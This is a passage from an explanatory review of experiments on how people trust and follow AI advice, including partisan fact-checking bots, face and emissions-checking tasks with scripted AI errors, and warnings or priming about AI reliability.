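People deferred to the bots whether the verdict was right or wrong. Wrongly calling a true headline false lowered trust about as much as correctly calling it true raised it. DeVerna and colleagues could not test what happens when a bot calls a false headline true. In this study, that error raised trust by less than half a point, so people seem to have been better at resisting a bot that endorsed a false story than one that rejected a true story. However, the bots gave few wrong verdicts, and those may have involved unusual headlines.

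Study 1 has no group that rated the headlines twice without a bot, and some people may have changed their answers because they were asked a second time. This could inflate all the measured changes, but it does not affect the comparison between the two bots.

### Matching and opposing politics

Whether a bot shared the reader's politics made little difference. In Study 1, trust in true headlines rose only slightly more when it did (Cliff's delta = 0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1). This means a random rating change with a matching bot would be larger than one with an opposing bot 11 percentage points more often than it would be smaller. For false headlines, He and colleagues found no effect of matching politics.

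A reader's distance from the bot mattered more when the headline was also unwelcome. He and colleagues scored both distances as the gap between two positions on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. For true headlines in Study 1, their model implies

change in trust per step of distance from the bot = 0.10 − 0.05 × distance from the headline

Suppose Ben is a conservative and a true headline is four steps to his left. Each step between him and the bot then reduces the rise in his trust by about 0.1 points. A bot four steps away would raise his trust by about 0.4 points less than one that shared his politics, a substantial difference when the average rise is 0.93. For a headline close to his own views, the equation implies that an opposing bot would be slightly more convincing. That makes some sense, since a left-wing source has no obvious motive to confirm good news for conservatives,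 but the direct comparisons for such headlines showed no significant difference.

This estimate depends on where participants placed the bot politically after using it, and an unwelcome verdict may have made the bot seem further from their own views. The 0.11 figure avoids this problem because it comes from the comparison based on how He and colleagues built the bots.

The experiment is also a mild test of political bias. Both bots usually reached the same, correct verdict and often cited the same fact-checking sites, so the bias lay in the wording and the other sources. DiGiuseppe and Robison's explicit warning of bias had a larger effect, perhaps because a direct accusation influences readers more than a leaning they have to infer from a list of newspapers.

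### When people choose the bot

In Study 2, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives preferred a bot that advertised the Guardian and MSNBC to one that advertised Fox News. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found a similar pattern on X, where people who ask Grok for fact checks are more likely to be Republicans and those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats.

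Correct verdicts moved people slightly more in Study 2 than in Study 1, but the two studies recruited different people, so this does not prove that letting people choose a bot made the bots more convincing. Study 2 also provides little evidence about opposing bots, because so few people picked one.

People's choice of bot affected which errors they saw. The right-leaning bot failed to confirm between 14% and 20% of true headlines, compared with 9% to 12% for the left-leaning one. Since both bots influenced people by similar amounts, anyone who preferred the right-leaning bot had a somewhat higher risk of losing trust in accurate news. In Study 2, conservatives still trusted true headlines less than liberals did after correct verdicts. He and colleagues suggest that distrust of sites such as Snopes, which both bots cited, may partly explain this.

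### Accuracy since early 2023

The bots were far more accurate than the version of ChatGPT that DeVerna and colleagues had used.

| | False headlines called false | True headlines called true |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), January 2023 | 90% | 15% |
| Left-leaning bot (GPT-5.1 with search) | 90–91% | 88–91% |
| Right-leaning bot (GPT-5.1 with search) | 85–91% | 80–86% |

All of the improvement was on true headlines. If "unsure" counts as wrong, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), overall accuracy rose from 52% to between about 83% and 91%. Web search probably accounts for most of the improvement, because it lets a model confirm recent stories.

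Search also made this test easier than checking a new rumour that no one has fact-checked yet. He and colleagues took their false headlines, and 38% of the true ones, from fact-checking organizations, and they told the bots to consult such sites. So in many cases a bot could find a verdict that professionals had already published.

The change in accuracy explains much of the contrast between these results and those of DeVerna and colleagues, whose participants gained no discernment. Suppose the people in Study 1 had received GPT-3.5's mix of verdicts on true headlines, which was 15% true, 65% unsure and 20% false, and had reacted to each kind of verdict as they did to the new bots. Their average change in trust would have been

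0.15 × 0.93 + 0.65 × (−0.63) + 0.20 × (−0.96) = −0.46

Trust in true news would have fallen by almost half a point. With the averages from Study 2, it would have risen by less than 0.1. In either case, most of the benefit for true headlines would disappear even if people's attitudes toward AI stayed the same.

### American and Chinese fact-checkers

People may also judge a system by the country it comes from. Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, showed 139 people in Singapore four health posts, two of them fake, and asked how credible each was. Participants then saw one of the fake posts again with a note saying that either a "U.S.-based AI model" or a "China-based AI model" had marked it as fake.

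On a five-point scale, the post's average credibility fell from 4.32 to 1.54. The fact-checker's country made a difference of 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.53), about a ninth of the total fall. The article's expectation is that people associate American systems with openness and Chinese ones with censorship, but neither its text nor its published figures show which country's fact-checker did better.

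Chua and Han conclude that the country mattered because it changed how credible people found the fact-checker. Perceived credibility accounted for 0.16 of the 0.32 points. They describe it as the full explanation because the remaining 0.16 points were not significant, but an estimate as large as the credibility effect is hardly evidence of no effect. Participants also rated the fact-checker's credibility after seeing its verdict, so the verdict may have influenced their ratings. Knowledge of AI did not detectably change these results. Personal interest in the topic apparently did, but the published estimate is positive while its confidence interval is entirely negative, so one of them must be wrong.

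A fall of 2.8 points is also suspiciously large. The bots in the previous experiment lowered trust in false headlines by about 0.8, even though they gave reasons and sources. Participants who saw the same post again with a red warning triangle could probably tell what answer the researchers expected.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports the opposite result for conversations, in which a model was equally persuasive whether people thought it was American or Chinese. Origin may have changed which kind of trust mattered. When people discussed politics with the supposedly Chinese model, those who trusted it to work well changed their attitudes more, while those who trusted it as they would a person changed them less. The researchers found this pattern after the fact and treat it as tentative. The two studies are compatible if origin matters mainly when people have little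 other information to judge by, since Chua and Han's label gave no reasons and a conversation gives many.

### What a general questionnaire misses

The ATAI and the GAAIS measure attitudes toward AI in general, not toward a particular system. Suppose Ana and Ben both score 4 out of 7 on general attitude, but Ana would rate the left-leaning bot 6 and the right-leaning one 2, and Ben would do the reverse. If these opinions determined how far they followed each bot, they would respond very differently to the same bot's verdict. Their general scores could not explain this difference, because those scores are identical.

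When an experiment attributes a verdict simply to "AI", as Hegemann's did, one participant may imagine Grok and another ChatGPT, and researchers can't tell which from a question about AI in general. This was probably a smaller problem in March 2023, when DeVerna and colleagues ran their experiment and ChatGPT was the only chatbot that many people had heard of.

Researchers can easily improve survey questions by naming the system. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a survey of DeepSeek and ChatGPT users in China, asked people whether DeepSeek was professional, accurate and good at complex tasks. It also asked whether they had trusted DeepSeek before using it, but satisfied users may remember more early trust than they had. Questions about fact checks should also cover whether the system favours one party and whether its owner would let it contradict him, since people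 can think a chatbot is highly capable and still expect it to be partisan.

The experiment with the two bots suggests that these opinions affect which system people consult more than how far they follow its verdict. But both bots were usually right and always gave reasons. If a biased system gave wrong verdicts that favoured one political side, the people most inclined to choose it would also see most of its errors.

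## AI advice that is often wrong: judging faces and checking data

DeVerna and colleagues used ChatGPT's own answers, so they had only four headlines on which to study over-reliance on a wrong "false" verdict. Other researchers write the "AI" advice themselves, so they can decide how often it is wrong. Two experiments of this kind, one on faces and one on company data, link favourable attitudes toward AI to worse performance. The data experiment is better evidence that people with favourable attitudes accept more of an AI's errors. In the face experiment, these people made more mistakes, but probably not because they followed the AI more.

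### Real and synthetic faces

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Nightingale and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or AI-generated. Half were real. Participants saw a prediction beside each face. The researchers told one group that the predictions came from "an algorithm trained to classify real and synthetic faces", and the other that they came from 100 humans with expertise in facial recognition, according to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*. The researchers had invented all the predictions and made exactly half of them correct.

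Participants had little chance to discover how poor this guidance was, because they got feedback only on three practice faces. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that feedback made a large difference when people discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI adviser. People who learned the right answer after each conversation came to trust an accurate adviser far more than one that was always wrong (67% of the time against 21%). Without feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

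The table shows how often Pearson and colleagues' participants agreed with the guidance. The bottom row shows the calculated agreement rate for someone who ignores the guidance and classifies 67% of faces correctly, the article's baseline from an earlier study.

| | Agreed with correct guidance (of 40) | Agreed with wrong guidance (of 40) | Faces classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI guidance | 30.5 | 17.9 | 66% |
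| Human guidance | 30.2 | 16.7 | 67% |
| Guidance ignored | 26.8 | 13.2 | 67% |

Whether the guidance was right or wrong, both groups agreed with it on about three to five more faces out of 40 than someone who ignored it would have. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. However, the 67% baseline may be too low. The article lists past accuracies for the selected faces, which average about 72%, and against that baseline the guidance did some harm. But the researchers chose the faces partly for their past accuracy, which tends to inflate the average.

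Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with it much more often when it was correct. This doesn't follow, because someone who never reads the guidance but gets most faces right would also agree with it more often when it is correct (bottom row). The difference would be 13.6 faces for her, and it averaged 13.0 for the participants.

The supposed source did not significantly affect accuracy or agreement. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* reports a similar result for people judging whether two faces matched. Volunteers said they distrusted identification by humans more than by computers, but labels from either source shifted their judgements equally.

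### Discriminability

Accuracy alone can't separate skill at a task from a habit of giving one answer. Pearson and colleagues therefore used discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), together with a measure of response bias, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means a person can't tell the two kinds of item apart, and a d′ of 3 is close to perfect. A c of 0 means the person doesn't lean toward either answer.

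The article defines a hit as a correct answer when the guidance was correct, and a false alarm as a wrong answer when the guidance was wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, both mean the person agreed with the guidance. So d′ measures how well people told correct guidance from wrong guidance, and a negative c means they tended to follow it. Normally, in a task like this, a hit would mean calling a real face real, and a false alarm would mean calling a synthetic face real.

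The article's negative c seems to measure deference to the guidance, although the article interprets it as a tendency to call faces real. The AI group agreed with 76% of the correct guidance and 45% of the wrong guidance, which gives a d′ of 0.85 and a c of −0.29. These values are close to the reported averages of 0.87 and −0.32, and small differences are expected because the researchers averaged individual scores.

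### Attitude and discriminability

The researchers found that people with fewer worries about AI tended to have a lower d′. They reverse the scoring of the negative GAAIS subscale, so a high score means few worries. Each additional point was associated with a d′ that was 0.15 lower across all participants (P = 0.004) and 0.19 lower in the AI group (P = 0.008). For a typical person in the AI group, a drop of 0.19 means about three more mistakes in 80 faces. The positive subscale, which measures enthusiasm about AI, did not predict d′.

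The results for c give little support to the idea that this happened because unworried people copied the AI's errors. Suppose Ana would classify 70% of faces correctly on her own, and she copies the guidance on a fifth of them without thinking. Her d′ would be 0.86 and her c −0.28, close to the AI group's averages. For copying alone to lower her d′ by another 0.19, she would have to copy the guidance on nearly half the faces, and her c would fall to about −0.66. A change that large should have been easy to detect, even with both groups in the same model, but GAAIS scores did not significantly predict c.

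The unworried participants were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but there was no clear sign that they followed the guidance more. They may have paid less attention. Participants also answered the GAAIS after the task, so their performance may have affected their attitudes, rather than the other way around as the researchers suppose. Someone good at judging faces would notice that the algorithm was often wrong and might finish the experiment with a lower opinion of AI. This would link good performance to negative attitudes in the AI group even if earlier attitudes had no effect.

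People who trusted others more had slightly lower values of c (−0.05 per point of trust, P = 0.03). The article describes this as a greater tendency to call faces real. If c measured deference, more trusting people followed the guidance a little more, which would fit the idea that general trust matters more than views of AI.

### Whether the AI source mattered

Nightingale told Lancaster University that the link between attitude and discriminability "was only the case for those who received AI guidance." The GAAIS slope was not significant in the human group, but that alone doesn't show that the two groups' slopes differ, and the main text reports no test of the difference.

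The published figures allow a rough estimate of the slope in the human group. The slope for all participants (−0.15) should be close to the average of the two groups' slopes, so if the AI group's slope was −0.19, the human group's was about −0.11. The difference of about 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.10, so the data are compatible with attitudes toward AI predicting performance equally well when no AI was involved.

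Pearson and colleagues also point out that trust in humans did not affect discriminability in the human group. This result is a poor comparison for the GAAIS result because the GAAIS measures attitudes toward AI itself, while the four trust items cover things like trusting new acquaintances until they give a reason not to. A person who is slow to trust strangers may still respect the combined opinion of 100 face experts. Even if the two slopes differed, the reason could be the questionnaires rather than whether the advice came from humans or AI.

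Age and sex may also explain some of the attitude effect. Older participants did worse at the task and women did better. Attitudes may also have differed by age and sex, as they did in the Australian survey, where older people were less negative about AI and men were more favourable. The researchers' final model included age and sex, but the main text doesn't give its GAAIS slope.

### Advice that is right half the time

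Guidance at chance accuracy contains no information about the faces. On the faces where Ana copies it, she is right 50% of the time instead of 70%. If she copies it on a fifth of them, her overall accuracy is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

and it falls further the more she copies. This makes over-reliance easy to see. It also means that anyone who does better than chance alone can't gain by copying more, so the experiment could never have shown that deferring to a good AI helps.

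*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows what such a design misses. The AI in the study was right 75% of the time. People followed 67.8% of its correct advice with one version of the interface and 77.4% with a second version, but they overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice with the first and only 35.4% with the second. With the second version, people deferred to the AI more and were no better at spotting its errors, yet their accuracy was about 67%, compared with 62% with the first. If the AI had been right half the time, the same behaviour would have led to an accuracy of about 56% with both versions.

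With a very accurate AI, people who trust it can do better than people who don't. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had people decide whether two photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with a simulated face-recognition system. The first set of data came from 101 people using a system that was 97.6% accurate. Those who said afterwards that they would rather work with a computer gained 12.9 percentage points from its help, while those who preferred a human partner gained 5.6. In a second experiment, 160 people answered questions about trust before and after using a 95% accurate system. People whose trust in automation was high relative to their confidence in themselves again gained more. On average, people still did worse with the system than it would have done alone, because they overruled it when it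 was right and missed some of its errors.

Trust in chatbots can both help and hurt accuracy within one experiment. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. With each additional standard deviation of trust in chatbots, people's odds of answering correctly were about 1.7 times as high when the chatbot was right and 0.7 times as high when it was wrong. Trust had no significant relation to accuracy across all six questions, so an analysis of overall accuracy would have missed that trusting people had twice the odds of agreeing with each wrong answer.

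Participants could look up the answers, and those who trusted chatbots less did so more often. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none of them. But as in the face experiment, the researchers asked about trust only at the end.

### Checking an AI's figures

The best evidence from attitudes measured before a task comes from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed people about AI and automation, using six items on a seven-point scale, and a week later invited them to a task that seemed unrelated. Because of the delay, the questions are unlikely to have influenced how people did the task.

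Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure for a particular year and category "according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written all the suggested figures themselves, modelling the errors on ones that language models had made with similar tables. They scored performance on the last seven of the ten tables, and four of those seven had a wrong suggestion.

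All the attitude results come from 1,230 of the 2,784 US crowdworkers in the final sample (44%). Too few of the people who had taken the attitude survey returned when invited, so the researchers recruited others without measuring their attitudes.

Beck and colleagues divided these people into quarters by attitude. Those in the two more sceptical quarters caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall than those in the two favourable quarters. They also rejected more correct suggestions, an error that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls under-reliance. Attitude was still associated with accuracy and missed errors after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Their article shows the size of these differences only in charts.

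Sceptics had an advantage because the suggestions were wrong for four of the seven tables. Someone who rejected every suggestion would have been right 57% of the time, and someone who accepted every suggestion 43%. Suppose Ben rejects both correct and wrong suggestions 10 percentage points more often than Ana. He would be 1.4 points more accurate in this experiment, but 8 points less accurate if only one suggestion in ten were wrong. The finding that sceptics miss fewer errors should therefore apply to other tasks better than the finding that they are more accurate.

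It is also uncertain whether sceptics responded differently to the AI, since they may simply be better at reading tables. Testing this would have required a group that extracted the figures without any suggestions, which the researchers acknowledge they did not have. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include such a comparison, for subjective text-labelling tasks. Suggestions from a language model strongly changed the labels people chose, and the model scored better when the researchers graded it against those labels. This confirms that suggestions influence reviewers, but it does not show that a reviewer's attitude toward AI determines how much.

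The people who never took the survey performed much like those in the favourable quarters. Beck and colleagues note that a company would normally get workers like these if it recruited reviewers without asking about their attitudes. If so, ordinary recruitment may produce reviewers who miss more of an AI's errors than a representative sample would.

### Attitude compared with effort, payment and first impressions

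Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the task. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI would last. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. Half could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

Early errors made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining tables, and neither did the bonus. Having to type a value made people reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. The abstract mentions only the errors they missed as a result, but accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68%) than without it (66%, P = 0.028). The difference was no longer significant in the model that adjusted for other characteristics.

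Attitude probably mattered more than any of these treatments. Each quarter of the attitude scale had only about 300 people, so a difference in accuracy between the most and least favourable quarters would have to be about 3 points to be statistically significant. In the version published in April 2026, Beck and colleagues again describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics.

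This ranking compares the gap between people at opposite ends of an attitude scale with the effect of a mild treatment, so it doesn't mean that changing attitudes would improve accuracy more than changing the task. The treatment was a one-in-ten chance of a £0.75 bonus, worth less than 8 pence on average, in a task that paid £1.95. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where the AI's advice was usually wrong, paying people for accuracy made them consult it less and answer more accurately. A better bonus might have had a similar effect on the emissions task, although the task's difficulty would have limited any improvement.

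How often participants caught errors also depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of typos such as swapped digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. One correct suggestion depended on a technical distinction between two ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly. Choosing sceptical reviewers is unlikely to help much with errors that hardly anyone knows enough to recognize.

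### Why political headlines gave a weaker result

Attitude predicted errors more clearly in the emissions task than in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, partly because the participants answered different questions. Beck and colleagues asked whether the AI was correct, which is close to asking how reliable it is, and attitudes toward AI predict reliability ratings fairly consistently. DeVerna and colleagues asked whether a headline was true, and someone who distrusts ChatGPT can still reach the same conclusion as ChatGPT for their own reasons.

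Participants in the emissions task could also check their doubts, because the table was on the same screen. If Ben suspects that the AI has misread a number, he can often find out by looking at the table. But if he suspects that ChatGPT is wrong about Trump's media company and doesn't look it up, he has only his own guess. Scepticism is more useful when checking is easy, but many people won't check even when they can, as shown by those who never visited a website in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

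Prior knowledge probably matters too. Few people have an opinion about a retailer's emissions or much practice at spotting synthetic faces, so they have little to weigh against the AI's answer. But when a headline is about a familiar politician, readers may remember the story or find it absurd, in which case their view of the AI influences them less.

In Amaddio and colleagues' experiments, people's politics predicted their belief in the false claim about gun ownership. When answers vary a lot for political reasons, an effect of attitude toward AI is harder to detect. Partisans may also reject an unwelcome verdict whatever they think of its source. People don't need a particular emissions figure to be true, so less competes with their general inclination to accept or doubt what an AI produces.

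Differences in stakes explain less. Pearson and colleagues paid everyone the same £5 however well they did, and people lose nothing by believing a false headline in a survey. Beck and colleagues could have tested whether the bonus weakened the effect of attitude, but they report interactions only between the three treatments. We therefore can't tell from their experiment whether a radiologist who likes AI would be as ready to accept its errors as a crowdworker checking emissions for a few pounds.

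The contrast also partly reflects a difference in design. DeVerna and colleagues had a control group without fact checks, while Beck and colleagues gave every participant suggestions, so their clearer result may include differences unrelated to AI. Attributing half of these suggestions to a human assistant would show whether the sceptics' advantage is specific to AI.

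## Experiments that change what people expect of AI

Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, but that may be because sceptics read tables more carefully. Since researchers can't randomly assign the attitudes people bring to an experiment, they can instead randomly vary what they tell people about a system just before it gives advice. Such messages often change how people rate the system or how readily they follow it. There is much less evidence that they help people tell the system's good advice from its bad.

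### What random assignment adds

If researchers warn a randomly chosen half of their participants that a chatbot makes mistakes, and that half follows its advice less, then the warning caused the difference, unless it arose by chance. This reasoning applies only to receiving the warning, not to believing it. Some participants won't believe it, and they may differ in other ways from those who do, so comparing the two groups has the same weakness as comparing people with different attitudes.

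People who follow less AI advice after a warning have not necessarily become better at judging it. Suppose Ana normally follows 90% of an AI's correct advice and 50% of its wrong advice. If a warning lowers both figures by 20 points, she has only become less willing to follow the AI, but if it lowers only the second, she has become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Researchers need to include both kinds of advice in an experiment to tell these effects apart.

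### One chatbot with three supposed motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) had 310 participants talk with a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers first told some participants that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, others that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them, and the rest that it had no motives. About half of the participants used a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model, and the others used ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

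The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues report them in their supplement.

| | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" | Told "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3: gives effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| ELIZA: gives effective mental health advice | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

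For GPT-3, the groups differed significantly on both questions. The "caring" message raised perceived effectiveness by almost a point, while the "manipulative" message hardly changed it. For ELIZA, none of the messages made a difference. Its ratings were already so low that they could hardly fall, but they could have risen a lot, so a favourable expectation evidently wasn't enough to improve ratings of a poor chatbot.

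According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people in the "caring" group believed what they had heard, compared with 44% in the "manipulative" group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a much larger gap when they compared people by the motive they perceived. Users who thought GPT-3 was caring rated its trustworthiness at 5.17, compared with 2.38 among those who thought it was manipulative. But they named the motive after the conversation, and a bad conversation could have made them suspect manipulation. The ELIZA results suggest that this happened. The assigned messages made no difference to trust in ELIZA, yet people who decided it was caring rated its trustworthiness at 3.13, compared with 1.35 among those who decided it was manipulative.

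The same caution applies to the feedback loop that MIT News describes, in which users' beliefs affect the tone of their messages and the chatbot replies in a similar tone. This analysis also groups people by the motive they perceived in the chatbot. With GPT-3, users who thought the chatbot was manipulative wrote increasingly negative messages, but those who thought it was caring did not write significantly more positive ones.

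The study has no measure of whether the advice was right, so it can't show whether any of these expectations helped people judge it.

### Warnings of political bias

Later work tested whether giving people an expectation about AI changes what they believe about the world. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison showed people one of three warnings, or no message, before ChatGPT argued against an economic misconception. One warning said only that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. Another said that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's views. The strongest warning added facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party.

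Without a message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the warning about training data and by 0.86 after the strongest warning. The general warning made no detectable difference. It weakened persuasion by an estimated 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 points stronger to 0.20 points weaker.

People who received the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they did not simply stop paying attention. Arguing with a source can expose its mistakes, but here ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful and to defend the consensus among economists. The warned participants therefore accepted less of what was probably good advice, and the experiment did not test whether the same suspicion would protect them from bad advice.

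### Warnings about error in a medical task

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants imagined that they were clinicians and decided whether tissue samples showed signs of an invented disease. The answer depended on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all of which had the same narrow 60/40 majority of one colour. Participants then judged 25 samples without the AI.

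In Experiment 1, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In Experiments 2 and 3, with 198 and 243 adults, some people instead read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased.

The table shows how often people followed the wrong advice and, for comparison, how often they rejected correct advice on the samples with an equally narrow majority of the other colour.

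| | Followed wrong advice | Rejected correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no figure | 29% | 5% |
| Experiment 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| Experiment 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2, no warning | 30% | 6% |
| Experiment 2, general warning | 17% | 6% |
| Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 3% |
| Experiment 3, general warning | 32% | 5% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from Experiment 1 that developers should emphasize an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. The averages point that way, but the 7-point difference between the two wordings was not significant (the standard error was about 6 points). Their conclusion depends on the finding that only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure, and then only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. Data Colada describes this mistake of assuming that two effects differ because one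 is significant and the other is not. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which both wordings made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations than giving no figure did, with no difference between the two.

People can know roughly how often an AI is wrong without recognizing when it is. Those who received no figure followed more wrong advice than either of the other groups, even though their later estimate of the AI's error rate, 22%, was the closest to the true 17%.

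A general warning had its best result in Experiment 2, where people followed much less of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice, so they were better at telling the two apart. In Experiment 3, the difference with the same warning was only 3 points, which was not significant. The gap between the two results could be due to chance. A rough average, weighted toward the more precise experiment, is a reduction of 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16. The warning probably helped, but less than Experiment 2 alone suggests.

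Some of the AI's influence lasted after the researchers switched it off. In Experiment 3, people who had read the warning then misjudged 15% of the samples the AI had been wrong about. Those who had not read it misjudged 24%, and a group that had never used the AI misjudged 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never used the AI. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was again not significant.

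These experiments are a poor test of whether warnings make people reject too much good advice, because participants barely needed advice. In Experiment 3, the AI-assisted phase included 20 samples with narrow majorities. A person working without the AI made about 1.7 errors on them. People with the AI made 3.7 errors if they were warned and 3.8 if they weren't, so they would have done best on these samples by ignoring it completely.

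### An instruction to stay sceptical

Advice was more useful in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), a study of 131 people. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, and others decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They did this once without help and again, at least a day later, with simulated AI advice. The advice was right about 80% of the time overall. It was right about 90% of the time at first, steadily worsened until it was right less than half the time, and then recovered.

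The researchers told all participants that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. They told one group to use its classifications and the other to use them cautiously. They also told the second group that some errors would be obvious and that human intuition was useful for spotting the rest.

Peters and Scharlau used d′ in its usual sense, to measure how well people told the two kinds of image apart. On average, d′ rose from 0.95 without the AI to 1.83 with it. For someone with no bias toward either answer, that is a rise from about 68% to 82% correct. The gain was 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. This difference is only about half a percentage point of accuracy, and the uncertainty intervals of the two estimates overlap, though the abstract describes the smaller gain as worse performance.

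The sceptical group accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the correct advice, while the other group accepted 46.0% and 85.9%, so the instruction made almost no difference to either figure. A more detailed analysis compared each person with their own unaided performance. Sceptical participants gained less from correct advice (1.4 against 1.5), a statistically credible difference. They also lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance. The instruction may have made people less willing to follow the AI, but there is no good evidence that it made them better at judging it.

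The instruction was a weak way of creating distrust, since the groups did not clearly differ in how much they said they trusted the advice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of real scepticism. Differences between individuals were larger, and people who reported more trust gained more from correct advice and lost more from wrong advice, much like the people who trusted chatbots in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

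The difficulty of the tasks may explain why Vicente and Matute's general warning seems to have worked better than this instruction. A general warning doesn't identify the wrong answers, so people have to find them themselves. In Vicente and Matute's tissue task, people could look again and see which colour was more common. In Peters and Scharlau's tasks, people who doubted the AI had to rely on their own judgement, which was right only about two-thirds of the time. A reader who doubts an AI's verdict on an unfamiliar headline is in a similar position, unless she looks up the story.

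The timing of a disclaimer could also matter. Peters and Scharlau cite one study in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation did not change attitudes toward a chatbot's answers, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed visible reduced over-reliance. Unwarranted warnings can also do harm. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

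### Conversational style and verification tools

A chatbot's manner can change what people expect of it without any explicit message. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a neutral or a warm chatbot. To keep the content the same, they had the warm version rewrite the neutral one's answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. This is worrying because the friendlier wording gave them no new reason to believe the answers. The difference in warmth was fairly small, since people rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

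Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, found a similar effect with 477 people who thought they were testing an AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, apparently because the assistant seemed less mechanical and so people relied less on the negative machine heuristic.

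Liao and Sundar also varied the tools people had for judging an AI's answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it before continuing, some could choose whether to click, and some had no tool. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked to check whether evidence supported the answer.

Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to check did so. They may have been suspicious already, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click. But the assistant was always wrong, so any tool that lowered trust would look successful, even one that made people doubt everything.

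A verification tool still has an advantage over a general warning because it can give people information about the particular answer in front of them. It could raise trust in true answers and lower it in false ones. To test this, researchers would need to add true answers to the design and measure belief in both kinds. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where half of the answers were true, people who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Participants chose their own sources, so these results may reflect who used each one.

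### How far a momentary expectation resembles an attitude

An assigned message usually concerns one system and comes minutes before the task. An attitude toward AI is broader and develops over years, from news, films, work and experience with many systems. Ben's attitude may have more to do with his job than with whether a chatbot gets its facts right.

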